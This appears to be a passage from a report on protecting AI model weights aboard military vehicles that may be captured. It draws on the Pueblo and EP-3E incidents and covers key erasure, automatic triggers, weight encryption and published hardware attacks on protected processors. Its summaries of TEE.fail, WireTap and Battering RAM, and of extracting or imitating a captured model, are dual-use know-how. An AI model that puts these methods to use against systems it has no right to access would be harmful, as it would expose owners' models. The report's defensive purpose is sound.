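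Erasing a key takes moments, so a crew can wait until capture is much more likely, but not until the last second. By then, whoever has to erase it may be wounded, or may believe, as most of the EP-3E's crew did, that the plane is about to sink. A sensible plan therefore starts early on slow steps that sacrifice little and saves for later the quick steps that sacrifice more.

A crew should destroy radios and navigation equipment later in the sequence. The EP-3E's crew disabled a radio and destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists while they still needed both.

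Bucher faced the same conflict on a larger scale when he considered scuttling the ship. Cox estimates that sinking it would have taken about two hours, and Bucher feared that it would sink only partway. The generators would have flooded first, cutting off the radio, and a message from Japan had told him that help was on the way. He wanted a ship that could still move when help came. The alert reached the aircraft carrier Enterprise only at 14:30, two minutes before the boarding, and its planes would have needed about three hours to arm and reach Wonsan. Bucher had no way of knowing this, so he overestimated the value of keeping the radio.

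### Phases, delegation and standing orders

#### Phased destruction

A crew that destroys material in phases can start with what it does not need while capture is still unlikely, so it loses very little if the alarm is false. Destruction comes too late if the enemy moves faster than the phases, or if the material that would do the most damage if captured is also the most useful and the crew therefore leaves it until last.

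Preparing for emergency destruction is much more useful if it includes destroying some material. If Bucher's order to prepare had meant burning everything the mission did not need, the crew would have had at least 92 minutes before the boarding, slightly more than the middle estimate of 85. Instead, they left most of the work until the shooting started.

#### Delegated authority

The formula needs two estimates, and on the Pueblo they came from different people. Bucher could see the North Koreans and judge the chance of capture, but according to Cox, he did not know what was really in the intelligence spaces because the Navy had decided he had no need to know. Lieutenant Harris, who did know, was below decks supervising the radio messages. On the EP-3E, Osborn had final responsibility for destruction but did not know about the most highly classified communications intelligence aboard.

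The person in charge of the material could have authority to destroy it without asking permission. False alarms would become more common, because that person sees less of what is happening outside. They might also destroy equipment that other crew members are using. Secret material would still survive if they misunderstood the situation, as the communications evaluator did. The assessors recommended naming the people who would lead the destruction, and their deputies, at every preflight briefing. This helps only if those people also hear the commander's decisions.

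The order to destroy is better left to someone aboard, because headquarters is too slow. No senior commander reached the radio before Osborn ended the EP-3E's last call from Lingshui. Headquarters often has better intelligence than the crew, so letting it decide would avoid some false alarms, but it is more useful for giving warnings before the crisis.

#### Orders fixed in advance

A standing order lets people who have time to think make the decision in advance. The Pentagon took this approach to resisting capture in July 1969, when, according to a report in Papers Past, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird announced guidance directing ships on patrol in sensitive areas to use "all measures available" against search and seizure. A captain under that order has less reason to wonder whether his superiors want him to fight, but the phrase doesn't specify when he should start burning papers.

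Standing orders to destroy equipment when a listed event occurs can cause needless destruction, for example after an emergency landing in an unfriendly country that would have returned the aircraft unopened. They fail to protect secrets when the danger takes a form nobody listed or the listed event comes too late. An order on the Pueblo to destroy everything at the first shot would have changed nothing, because Bucher did that anyway. The threat at 12:27 would have been a better trigger, leaving 125 minutes for destruction. An enemy who learns the rule can also avoid the listed event, for example by boarding without firing.

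### Automatic triggers

A device that erases a secret by itself doesn't depend on anyone hearing an announcement or guessing the enemy's intentions. It has to rely on something it can measure, however, and the measurement can be wrong in both directions:

| Trigger | Needless erasure | Secret left intact |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of contact with the owner | Radio failure, bad reception or jamming | The link still works during the capture, or the captor imitates the owner |
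| Leaving a permitted area | Storm, detour or false satellite positions | Capture inside the area, or false positions that hide the move |
| Intrusion sensor | Repairs, a collision or gunfire | The captor gets past the sensor, or uses the device without opening it |
| Expiring key | No renewal arrives although the vehicle is safe | The captor extracts the secret before the key expires |

The two captures show how hard it is to set a trigger that destroys secrets when contact is lost. The Pueblo kept radio silence from 12 to 22 January, so a trigger that required it to transmit every day would have gone off during a normal patrol. A trigger that only required it to receive a signal would have avoided this, since the ship was listening to the Navy's broadcast throughout. But during the attack the ship was in contact with Japan until the boarding, and the EP-3E's satellite radio worked on the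 runway at Lingshui. In both cases, a trigger that went off only when the link failed would have left the secrets intact for most or all of the time that mattered.

A boundary would not have helped the Pueblo much either. By the US account, the North Koreans attacked it about 15 nautical miles from land, outside the 13-mile limit in its orders. A trigger at 13 miles would probably have gone off only as the attackers brought the ship in, when little or no time for destruction remained. A device that also enforced the orders' outer limit of 60 miles might have erased the ship's secrets on the way north, when a winter storm drove it some 70 miles out to sea.

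The EP-3E was well outside China's 12-mile territorial limit when the fighter hit it. At the 240 knots the crew reported, it would have flown the 12 miles from that limit to the coast in three minutes. A crew could erase a key in that time but not overwrite a disk, which took three hours on the Air Force's RC-135.

An intrusion sensor is the last trigger to activate, because it responds only once someone is touching the equipment. By then capture is often almost certain, so the sensor suits only secrets that the device can erase at once. It would also have to distinguish tampering from the shock of an aircraft rolling nearly upside down.

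With expiring keys, the owner has to choose how long each key lasts. If a key lasts 24 hours and capture can come at any moment, the captor has 12 hours on average before it expires. The North Koreans had the Pueblo at a dock six hours after boarding it. A one-hour key leaves the captor much less time, but an hour of bad reception can then disable a vehicle that nobody has captured. The great advantage of this method is that the owner only has to stop renewing the key. In both captures, American listeners knew of the emergency before the enemy took control, so they could have withheld the next renewal if the equipment had used expiring keys.

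#### An enemy who provokes erasure

An enemy can use jamming to make vehicles erase their models needlessly. Suppose it jams 30 vehicles and captures one of them. The probability that any one of the 30 is the captured vehicle is 1/30, or 3.3 percent. If a needless erasure does 1 unit of harm (C = 1) and a captured model does 20 (L = 20), this is below the threshold for erasing. If all 30 vehicles erase their models anyway, the 29 needless erasures do 29 units of harm to prevent 20, so the jamming does more damage than capturing a model would have.

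If the harm from each needless erasure, C, is only 0.05, the total harm from needless erasures is 1.45, and erasing is clearly worthwhile. But C stays that low only if the vehicles can do without their models until the owner reloads them. If reloading needs the same radio link, the jamming prevents that too, and a vehicle that needs its model to get home may be lost, which brings C back to 1 or higher. An enemy who discovers that jamming erases models will also jam more often, which makes each loss of contact weaker evidence of capture.

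Requiring two triggers at once reduces needless erasures but leaves more captures undetected. If each trigger has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and the causes are independent, both give a false alarm together only 1 percent of the time. If each trigger independently misses 10 percent of captures, the pair misses 19 percent. Loss of contact and a satellite position are a poor pair because one enemy can interfere with both. Loss of contact and an opened case would be harder to fake from a distance, but the device would then react only after the captor had reached it.

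Automatic triggers therefore make most sense for secrets that are quick to erase, easy to restore and not needed in the meantime. If a vehicle depends on the model and has a crew, it may be better for the trigger to give a warning and start a short countdown that the crew can cancel. The crew can then stop a false alarm, and the system still erases the model if they are dead, captured or too busy to respond.

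### Why crew safety limits the rule

The EP-3E squadron's plan stated that emergency destruction was secondary to the safety of the crew. The formula does not include this priority. If L is large enough, the threshold falls towards zero and the formula would justify destruction by almost any means, including actions that could kill people. To follow the plan, the commander must first rule out any method that puts the crew in serious danger and then use the threshold to choose among the rest.

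This would exclude scuttling the Pueblo, because Cox thought the crew would have had little chance of surviving in near-freezing water and air. It would also exclude destroying a radio needed for rescue, even if it contained secrets. Throwing papers from the EP-3E's open hatch is a harder case. It was dangerous enough that three people had to hold on to the man doing it, but the danger was probably small compared with that of the landing they were about to attempt.

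The Navy did not apply one clear standard. The Pueblo's court of inquiry thought the men should have accepted "the minimum risk of exposure" on deck to get rid of the bags. Bucher wrote that he was turning the ship back towards the sea, to give his men more time, when the North Koreans fired the shots that killed Fireman Hodges. He wondered afterwards whether the few minutes had been worth it. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he had stopped the ship to check on the progress of the destruction. In both accounts, he was trying to get more secrets destroyed.

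Once the EP-3E was on the ground at Lingshui, capture was certain, so the threshold for ordering destruction no longer mattered. The crew still had to judge how much they could destroy without alarming the armed men outside. Osborn ordered everyone off when he thought the soldiers were becoming impatient. If the crew's safety comes first, this was a sound decision, even though secrets were still aboard.

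The same priority applies to an AI model that helps fly a damaged aircraft or keep a vehicle's crew alive. It is as necessary as the pilots' checklists, and an automatic trigger must not erase it in flight, even if waiting means the captor may get a working copy.

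## Encrypting an onboard AI model so that erasing a key disables it

An owner who encrypts an onboard model's weights in advance can disable the model by erasing a key a few dozen bytes long. The encrypted weights stay on the vehicle, so after a false alarm someone can reload the key and run the model again. The EP-3E's crew disabled sixteen cipher machines in much this way, but had no such option for its laptops.

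### How the design works

At the base, the owner generates a random 256-bit data key, encrypts the weights with it, and copies only the encrypted file to the vehicle. The vehicle needs the data key every time it starts, so it stores that key encrypted, or "wrapped", with a second key. A secure chip holds this wrapping key and uses it internally without revealing it to the rest of the computer.

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for language models on phones. Ordinary flash storage holds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. Only a small protected operating system can unwrap the key, and it gives the key only to the program that runs the model.

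Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, proposes a similar hierarchy for the AI chips in vehicles and other devices that strangers can physically reach. The manufacturer gives each chip its own pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the chip can decrypt, because its private key is burned into tiny fuses inside it. The owner prepares a small file for each chip:

B = Encrypt(public key, k ∥ h)

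Here k is the data key, h is a digital fingerprint identifying the program allowed to use it, and ∥ means that the two are joined end to end. Someone who copies B and the encrypted weights to another computer cannot decrypt the weights, because no other chip can open B.

Before releasing the data key, the vehicle has to check its own software. At startup, the hardware verifies the signature on the first program, which verifies the next one, and so on. In Naskar's design, the secure part of the chip then opens B, compares h with the identity of the program requesting the key, and withholds the key if they differ. Without this check, a captor could install a program that requests the key and copies out the weights.

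The vehicle next decrypts the weights into working memory. Wang and colleagues use memory that the hardware closes to the ordinary operating system. Decrypting an 8 GB model took 0.9 seconds on their test board, but a protected start added 11.6 seconds in total, mostly for finding memory, reading the file and setting up the software. They shortened the wait by decrypting later parts of the model while the processor worked on earlier ones. The finished system took on average 5 to 28 percent longer than an unprotected version to produce its first word, depending on the model and task, and then wrote 1 to 5 percent more slowly.

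Naskar proposes keeping even working memory encrypted. A circuit would decrypt the weights 64 bytes at a time as they enter the AI processor, so only a few megabytes would be readable at any moment. He projects that the memory would run at 98.4 percent of its normal speed, but nobody has built the chip yet.

#### Erasing the key and restoring it

When a crew member gives the command, or a sensor detects an intrusion, the secure chip erases the wrapping key. This makes the wrapped data key and the stored weights useless. The computer must also clear the unwrapped data key and any readable weights from working memory. At the memory speed in Naskar's calculations, 22.4 GB a second, clearing 4 GB takes about 0.2 seconds and clearing 140 GB takes about six. Wang and colleagues' system keeps some readable weights in protected memory between uses to save time, and an emergency command would have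 to clear those too.

Neither design is ready for a crew that needs to disable its equipment before capture, because both are meant to stop people copying a model from a device that should keep working. Naskar's chip clears its working copy of the key and the readable weights within 10 microseconds, but only to protect them when the processor switches to another program. Afterwards, the chip opens B and loads the key again. The private key in the fuses survives, so a captor with an intact vehicle could switch it on. The phone system also relies on a hardware key that stays in the device.

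An owner could close this gap by adding a wrapping key in memory that the chip can erase. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar responses for AI chips, including deleting a key that the chip needs to start and blowing fuses. It also describes enclosures that derive a key from their own physical structure. Cutting into one changes the structure, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This works even if the battery is dead, which would be useful in a wreck, but it doesn't disable the key if the captor leaves the enclosure intact.

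After a false alarm, the owner can restore a 32-byte key over a very poor radio link. At one megabit a second, the key takes less than a millisecond to send, while 4 GB of weights would take almost nine hours. If someone else has had the vehicle, the owner should check the weights before restoring the key. Naskar's encryption hides the weights but does not detect changes to them, and he warns that an attacker with access to the memory could alter bits to cause particular mistakes. He calls this the most important gap in his design. The EP-3E's assessors had a similar worry when they searched the returned aircraft for bugs.

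Separate keys also let a crew disable one model and keep another. For example, it could disable a target-recognition model early and keep running the model that helps fly a damaged aircraft.

### Overwriting the weights or erasing the key

The size of a model in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At a writing speed of 500 MB a second, the times are:

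| What the vehicle erases | Size | Time to overwrite once |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 8 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits | 140 GB | 280 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Less than a microsecond |

The last figure covers only the time spent writing. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) write in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft NIST guide, that a complete cryptographic erase takes "a fraction of a second".

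Overwriting is much faster than it was in 2001, when the Air Force's RC-135 needed three hours for its disks. At today's speeds, the EP-3E's crew could have overwritten the larger model several times during their 26 minutes on the ground. But a small drone that loses lift at 120 metres hits the ground about five seconds later, ignoring air resistance, and the impact may cut the power before an eight-second overwrite finishes.

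Many AI models on drones are far smaller than those in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a test flight in Sweden that used YOLOv8 Nano, an object-detection model. That model has about 3 million parameters, or 6 MB at 16 bits each, which a drone could overwrite in about a hundredth of a second. Speed is therefore no reason to erase a key instead of overwriting a model this small.

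A better reason is that overwriting flash memory can miss data. Flash cells wear out, so the drive's controller spreads writes across them. When a program overwrites a file, the controller often puts the new data in fresh cells and marks the old ones as free, but the old data can stay there for some time. Drives also contain spare cells that ordinary programs cannot reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of cells, of which the user can address 900 GB. Overwriting all 900 GB may still miss the other 124 GB, about 12 percent of the drive. A captor could remove the memory chips and read the missed data directly.

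Many drives have a built-in command that erases all their cells, including the spare ones, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. Overwriting also fails on a damaged drive. Physical destruction may not work either. Air Force special operations crews planned in 2001 to shoot holes through drives with a pistol, but according to the draft guide, this may leave parts of a drive readable in a laboratory.

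### When erasing the key fails

Cryptographic erase does not remove weights that someone stored on the vehicle before turning on encryption. If technicians test an unencrypted model on a drone and then encrypt it, the flash memory may still hold parts of the unencrypted copy in cells that the controller has marked as free. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase in such a case, or when nobody knows whether unencrypted data was stored. The vehicle's software can cause the same problem later, for example by saving the contents of working memory to storage after a crash.

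Copies of the key can also survive in a backup, with a third party or elsewhere on the same drive. The draft guide warns especially about software encryption, which tends to keep its keys where other programs can reach them. People usually back up keys because losing the only one means losing the data, but the owner of an AI model still has the original weights at base and can do without a backup key. After a false alarm, the owner would have to encrypt the weights again and copy the whole file to the vehicle.

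Many vehicles may also share a data key. Naskar uses one data key per model and wraps it separately for each chip. If 600 vehicles carry the model, as 600 places held copies of some KW-7 key lists, erasing the key in one leaves it in the other 599, and a captor who extracts it from any of those can decrypt the file in every vehicle. Giving each vehicle its own data key prevents this and takes little computing time. If encryption is as fast as the decryption that Wang and colleagues measured, encrypting an 8 GB model separately for 600 vehicles would take about nine minutes, not counting the copying. But every copy contains the same model, so one vehicle that fails to erase its key can still expose it.

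A long key can be weak if the device generated it badly. A 256-bit key calculated from a 32-bit random number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a captor trying a billion a second would find it within about 4.3 seconds.

Finally, a mistake in the encryption can make the key unnecessary. Naskar's design adds a stream of key bits to the weights, as the KW-7 did with its messages. If two blocks of weights, m₁ and m₂, get the same key stream s, then adding the encrypted blocks together removes it:

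(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Models often contain long runs of zeros. Wherever m₂ is zero, the result is m₁, so erasing the key afterwards does not protect it. Naskar prevents this by making the key stream depend on where each block sits in memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports a related weakness in systems that scramble weights instead of encrypting them. These systems reused secret values, which let an attacker recover the whole model.

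### What the standards require

Chandramouli and Hibbard completed the second revision of SP 800-88, NIST's guide to erasing storage, in September 2025. It replaced a version from December 2014. The warnings above come from a July 2025 draft, which NIST withdrew when the final version appeared. The notice of publication, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), lists several changes to the advice on cryptographic erase. The guide now allows more types of key, refers to an international standard for zeroizing them, and explains when an owner may use keys managed outside the device. For other methods, it refers readers to an industry standard, NSA's specifications or a standard that their own organization has approved.

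According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final text requires that everything sensitive on the device was encrypted with a strength of at least 128 bits, and that the organization erase all related keys, including wrapping keys. The organization must also record each erasure in detail, which a crew under fire could hardly do by hand.

The guide has limited authority over military vehicles. The draft stated that NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems, which generally include weapons and intelligence systems, unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. Like NSA's disk-wiping instructions in 2001, the guide covers disposing of storage or reusing it, not emergencies. A successful erase requires the same technical conditions in an emergency, but the guide does not specify who orders the erase or how a crew confirms that it worked.

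A separate NIST standard, FIPS 140-3, covers the hardware and software that hold keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) gives its date as 22 March 2019, and Cooper and Schaffer (2019) record that it replaced a standard from May 2001. It defines four levels of security. A table by the testing company atsec (2019) sets out the physical protection at each:

| Level | Physical protection |
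|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects the opening of covers and doors and responds |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole module, with protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a module that detects tampering should immediately zeroize all its unprotected secrets. FIPS 140-3 doesn't require this response at levels 1 and 2, so a manufacturer can truthfully advertise a module as meeting the standard even if it does nothing when a captor opens it. A level 3 module responds when its cover is opened, but a captor might cut through a wall instead. Level 4 modules are designed to detect that too.

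Attackers can heat, chill or underpower a module to make it malfunction. The protection against these abnormal conditions needs care on a vehicle, because cold weather might trigger it if the module's temperature range is too narrow. The Swedish test flight, for example, took place at −18 °C.

FIPS 140-3 takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC published the third edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in February 2025, so a buyer should ask which edition the testing laboratory used. The certificate covers only the module that protects the key, not the AI processor next to it, which handles the readable weights while the model runs.

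### Where to keep the key

The owner can leave the key in the vehicle between missions, load it from a removable device before departure, send it by radio, or split it between several places. Each choice protects against some combinations of capture, lost contact and betrayal better than others:

| Where the key is | What a captor gets if nobody erases it | When contact is lost | What an insider could sell |
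|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle's secure chip | A vehicle that starts and runs the model | The model keeps working and can restart | The chip's keys, if copied during installation |
| In a loader that stays at base | The key, but only while the vehicle has power | The model works until the power fails | Any key that passes through the loader |
| Sent by radio for each mission | That mission's key, while it is valid and the vehicle has power | The model works until the key expires, but may be unable to restart | Keys from the central server, perhaps for the whole fleet |
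| Half in the chip, half elsewhere | One half, or the complete key if the model is running | Depends on how the other half reaches the vehicle | One half |

#### In the vehicle

A key that stays in the chip suits an aircraft whose crew may have to restart its computers after an accident. Few people handle the key, which limits the opportunities to steal it. But the weights are safe after a capture only if someone or something erases the key in time, or if the chip withstands everything the captor tries.

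#### In a removable loader

If the vehicle holds the key only in memory that needs power, a crash that cuts the power erases the key. A brief electrical fault in flight also erases it, and the model then cannot restart until the vehicle returns to base. A small backup battery would prevent this, but it would also preserve the key in a wreck. The device that loads the key has to stay at base, because if the crew brings it along, a captor has another chance to get the key.

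People who handle key loaders could copy and sell the keys, as John Walker did with the Navy's key lists. A model's key would be harder to exploit, though. Soviet stations could record the Navy's encrypted messages from a distance, but the buyer of a model's key would also need the encrypted weights, which usually means capturing a vehicle or finding a second insider. If the owner encrypts the weights with a new key before each mission, last month's key will not decrypt the file on a vehicle captured today. The owner should still destroy used keys promptly, because an older encrypted copy may survive in the flash memory's spare cells.

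#### By radio

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* predicts that drones will fight where communications are unreliable or absent, and where enemies can jam their links. This is a reason not to make the model depend on receiving a key after launch. Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish military AI supplier Scaleout, takes the same view in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. His company's systems keep running the last approved model when they lose contact. A system could still do this if it received its key just before launch, but not if the key had to be renewed every hour.

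Radio delivery also lets an enemy record the wrapped key. If the base encrypts each mission's key with the chip's permanent public key, the enemy can later unwrap the recording by extracting the private key from a captured vehicle, even if the vehicle has erased its own copy of the mission key. The Pueblo's expired keys created the same danger for recorded messages. To protect the mission key, the base and the vehicle can agree on a temporary wrapping key for each delivery and erase the temporary key immediately afterwards.

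#### Split between parties

To split a key k, the owner chooses a random number a of the same length and calculates b = k ⊕ a. The vehicle recovers k by calculating a ⊕ b. For example, if k is 1101 and a is 1011, then b is 0110. Someone who has only a learns nothing about k, because every possible k matches some value of b.

If a is in the vehicle's chip and b is with an officer at base, neither a capture nor a corrupt officer is enough to expose the model. The two together expose it unless the vehicle has erased a. The same combination of captured equipment and purchased keys threatened the KW-7. The owner can divide b between two officers, so that a captor has to corrupt both, but then the vehicle cannot start if either is unavailable.

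For a drone on a short flight, the best choice is probably to load the key at launch into memory that holds data only while powered. This needs no radio link, and a crash that cuts the power erases the key. A crewed aircraft has more reason to keep an erasable key on board, because its crew may need to restart the model and can order the key erased.

### Who uses this for AI models

Most published work is about stopping customers from copying a company's model. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found most mobile apps left their models unprotected, and the rest encrypted only the stored file, leaving the weights exposed in memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews many proposed defences for phones and small connected devices, including some against physical attacks on memory.

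Several of these systems scramble the weights instead of keeping the whole model in protected memory. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) explains that protected areas have little memory and are slower than the processors that normally run language models, so these systems do the heavy calculations on the ordinary processor and the lighter ones in the protected area. *Amulet* (2025) reduces the exchanges between the two to one before and one after each run of the model, and offers a mathematical proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. Erasing the secret that undoes the scrambling should disable such a model too. But other scrambling schemes have failed, and standard encryption has had far more scrutiny, so encryption is the safer choice for a vehicle that might be captured.

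*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using security chips to tie licensed weights to one device and says that, to its authors' knowledge, the idea is new. Naskar had published a design with the same property four months earlier. The two groups seem to have been unaware of each other, which suggests that the field has no established product to copy.

The designs also assume a weaker attacker than a government with a captured vehicle. Wang and colleagues leave out physical attacks on memory. Naskar covers those but leaves out cutting open the chip, disturbing it to cause errors, and measuring its power use to infer the key. China had the EP-3E for many weeks, enough time to try all of these attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that today's protected processors "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". It proposes a "secure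 weight module", a device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure.

There is little public evidence that armed forces encrypt onboard models and erase the keys. The clearest recent report, DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), describes an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial AI computer, on a Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Tom's Hardware describes the Swedish demonstrations in some detail but doesn't mention any protection for the weights. Two trade press reports cannot establish what armed forces generally do, and a force that protected its models would have good reason not to publish how.

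Some forces may also have decided that the protection is not worth the trouble. Anyone can download the standard version of YOLOv8 Nano, so a captor would gain only what the owner added by further training. That could still matter, because a model trained to recognize particular vehicles might let an enemy test which camouflage defeats it.

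## What key erasure leaves exposed: running models, copied weights and unattended vehicles

Erasing a key disables an onboard model only if the captor has not already accessed the decrypted weights. At least part of the weights must be readable while the model runs. A drone that comes down intact with a charged battery may still be running its model, with nobody aboard to order anything erased.

### What the captor controls

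An enemy who finds a vehicle switched off gets an encrypted file and a chip that may not release the key. If the vehicle is running, the chip has already released the key. The enemy can keep the battery charged so that the memory never clears, block any radio command to erase, and attach instruments to the circuits.

Weights can also remain exposed for a time after a device loses power. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposed design for small devices that process data inside their memory, lists several physical threats to data outside the processor. Attackers can read the data on its way to memory, tamper with it, or recover it from memory chips, whose contents take time to fade after a power cut. A drone that holds its key only in powered memory should therefore keep a small power reserve to overwrite the key when the main supply fails.

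Another defence is to encrypt working memory, as Naskar proposes for his chip. Intel and AMD already sell server processors that do this, so that customers can rent computers without trusting the company that runs them. Recent research has tested how well this protection holds up when the attacker has the machine.

### Cheap attacks on protected processors

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that used a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which SecurityWeek described in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail*, from the same two universities, then extended WireTap to newer memory.

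| Attack | What it achieved | Cost of the device | Memory type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Read and changed protected memory on Intel processors, and also broke AMD's protection | Under 50 euros | DDR4 |
| WireTap | Extracted the key with which an Intel processor proves that it is genuine | Under $1,000 | DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Broke newer Intel and AMD protection, and the proof of genuineness for Nvidia's AI processors | Under $1,000 | DDR5 |

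*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, but the attacker must also have taken over the operating system. Taking it over is easier for someone who has the machine and weeks to work on it.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always gives the same encrypted result until the key changes, so an observer can tell when a value recurs. The KW-7's designers had avoided a similar weakness around 1960 by starting every message with random characters. Fixing the processors requires changing their encryption hardware, so owners of existing machines cannot do it with a software update.

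The vendors mostly answered that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel recommended keeping servers in secure premises, according to The Hacker News (2025). When the third attack appeared, Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that AMD also published an advisory and has introduced measures against some attacks on memory. Intel's advice is reasonable for a data centre, but a drone's owner cannot follow it once the drone is over enemy territory.

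Stealing the key that proves a processor is genuine may do more harm than reading part of its memory. A protected processor uses this key to sign a statement of which software it is running, and a remote server can check the signature before sending any secrets. If a vehicle receives its model key by radio, a captor with the signing key could pretend the vehicle is intact and request the next model key. The owner's server would have to reject the vehicle's requests as soon as anyone suspected its capture.

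*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that needs no added device. Its software exploited faults in the circuit that controls the chip's fuses to extract a root secret, from which the processor derives the keys that prove its identity. Naskar's proposed AI chip also stores its private key in fuses. That chip may not have the same faults, but unlike the Navy's key lists, a key burned into a chip cannot be replaced after it leaks.

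These results concern keys and protected memory in general, not AI models. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security website, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. The one-line entry is weak evidence of how complete the copy was, but it suggests that weights are a practical target.

#### Which results apply to a drone's computer

The researchers tested server processors, chiefly Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC. Small onboard computers are built differently. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, which investigators keep finding in Russian weapons, has Arm processor cores, and its memory chips are soldered to the board, so a device made for a server's memory slot would not fit. The 2025 prices therefore do not indicate the cost of attacking a Jetson.

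That does not make the Jetson safer. If a small computer leaves its working memory unencrypted, a captor has no encryption to defeat. If it does encrypt the memory, its designers need to check that the same data does not always produce the same encrypted result. *TEE Anchor*'s more general finding also applies to vehicles, because it attributes much of a data centre's resistance to guards and locked doors, which a captured vehicle lacks.

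### Nothing recalls a copied model

Replacing a stolen cipher key protects all later messages, because the old key cannot decrypt them. Copied weights keep working without anything further from the owner, and retraining the original model does not change them. Given the same image, they will produce the same answer in ten years as they do today. The EP-3E's signals analysis software is therefore a closer precedent than its cipher keys, because NSA could update its own copies but could not disable the one in China.

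A copied model does become less useful as the battlefield changes. Target-recognition models need constant new data because enemies keep changing how they hide, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. The study gives the example of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognizes aircraft by sound. When a new drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates every station remotely. A copy stolen before the update would not recognize the new drone.

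Frequent retraining is the closest equivalent to supersession, but it only limits what an old copy reveals about the current model. The captor can still use the old copy to recognize everything it was trained to recognize. Weaknesses may also survive retraining, since models trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes.

### Learning from a model without copying it

A captor who cannot extract the weights may still be able to run the model on pictures and record its outputs. Encryption does not prevent this while the vehicle has its key, because the vehicle decrypts the model for anyone who switches the vehicle on.

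The most useful thing for a captor to learn about a military model is probably what it fails to recognize. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, tests its models on separate images of Russian equipment, including tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. A Russian unit with a captured Ukrainian model could run the same test to choose the best cover. Real-time video analysis requires processing at least 30 frames a second, according to CSIS, and at that rate a module could process about 2.6 million images a day. The captor could also record the outputs and use them to train an imitation that behaves much like the original but contains none of its weights.

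A company that runs a model on its server can limit how many questions each user asks and look for suspicious patterns, but an onboard model can't reliably distinguish a captor's tests from a busy mission. The owner can still make each answer less informative, for example by having the computer steer the drone without reporting a confidence score for every object it detects. The owner's technicians then have less information for diagnosing the model's mistakes.

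### What Ukraine found in captured Russian weapons

The best public record of captured AI hardware comes from Ukraine. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that searches for and selects targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone's computer was built around a Jetson Orin. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card and presumably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain.

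| Weapon | Reported | What investigators described |
|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | June 2025 | Jetson Orin, modem, single satellite-navigation module |
| Shahed drone, MS series | June 2025 | Jetson Orin, infrared camera, radio modem |
| S-71 cruise missile | August 2026 | Jetson Orin |
| Molniya drone | August 2026 | Jetson Orin, readable terrain images, code showing the types of target |

*Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the drone's computer compares camera images with "downloaded models", which might mean AI models or just reference pictures. Ukraine also says it found an Nvidia Jetson module in a Russian cruise missile. The module resembled a version with 8 or 16 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, which would be too little to hold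 a 140 GB language model.

The most informative case is the Molniya, the unencrypted drone from the July 2026 attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which recounts a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and examined code that they said showed what it had been trained to attack. Some of the drones exploded, while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones had no encryption either. Both articles rely on the same investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts.

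None of these reports mentions anyone recovering or copying weights, but Ukraine very likely could have done so with the Molniya. The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, so its model had to be on board, and people who could read the code and images probably had access to the weights in the same storage.

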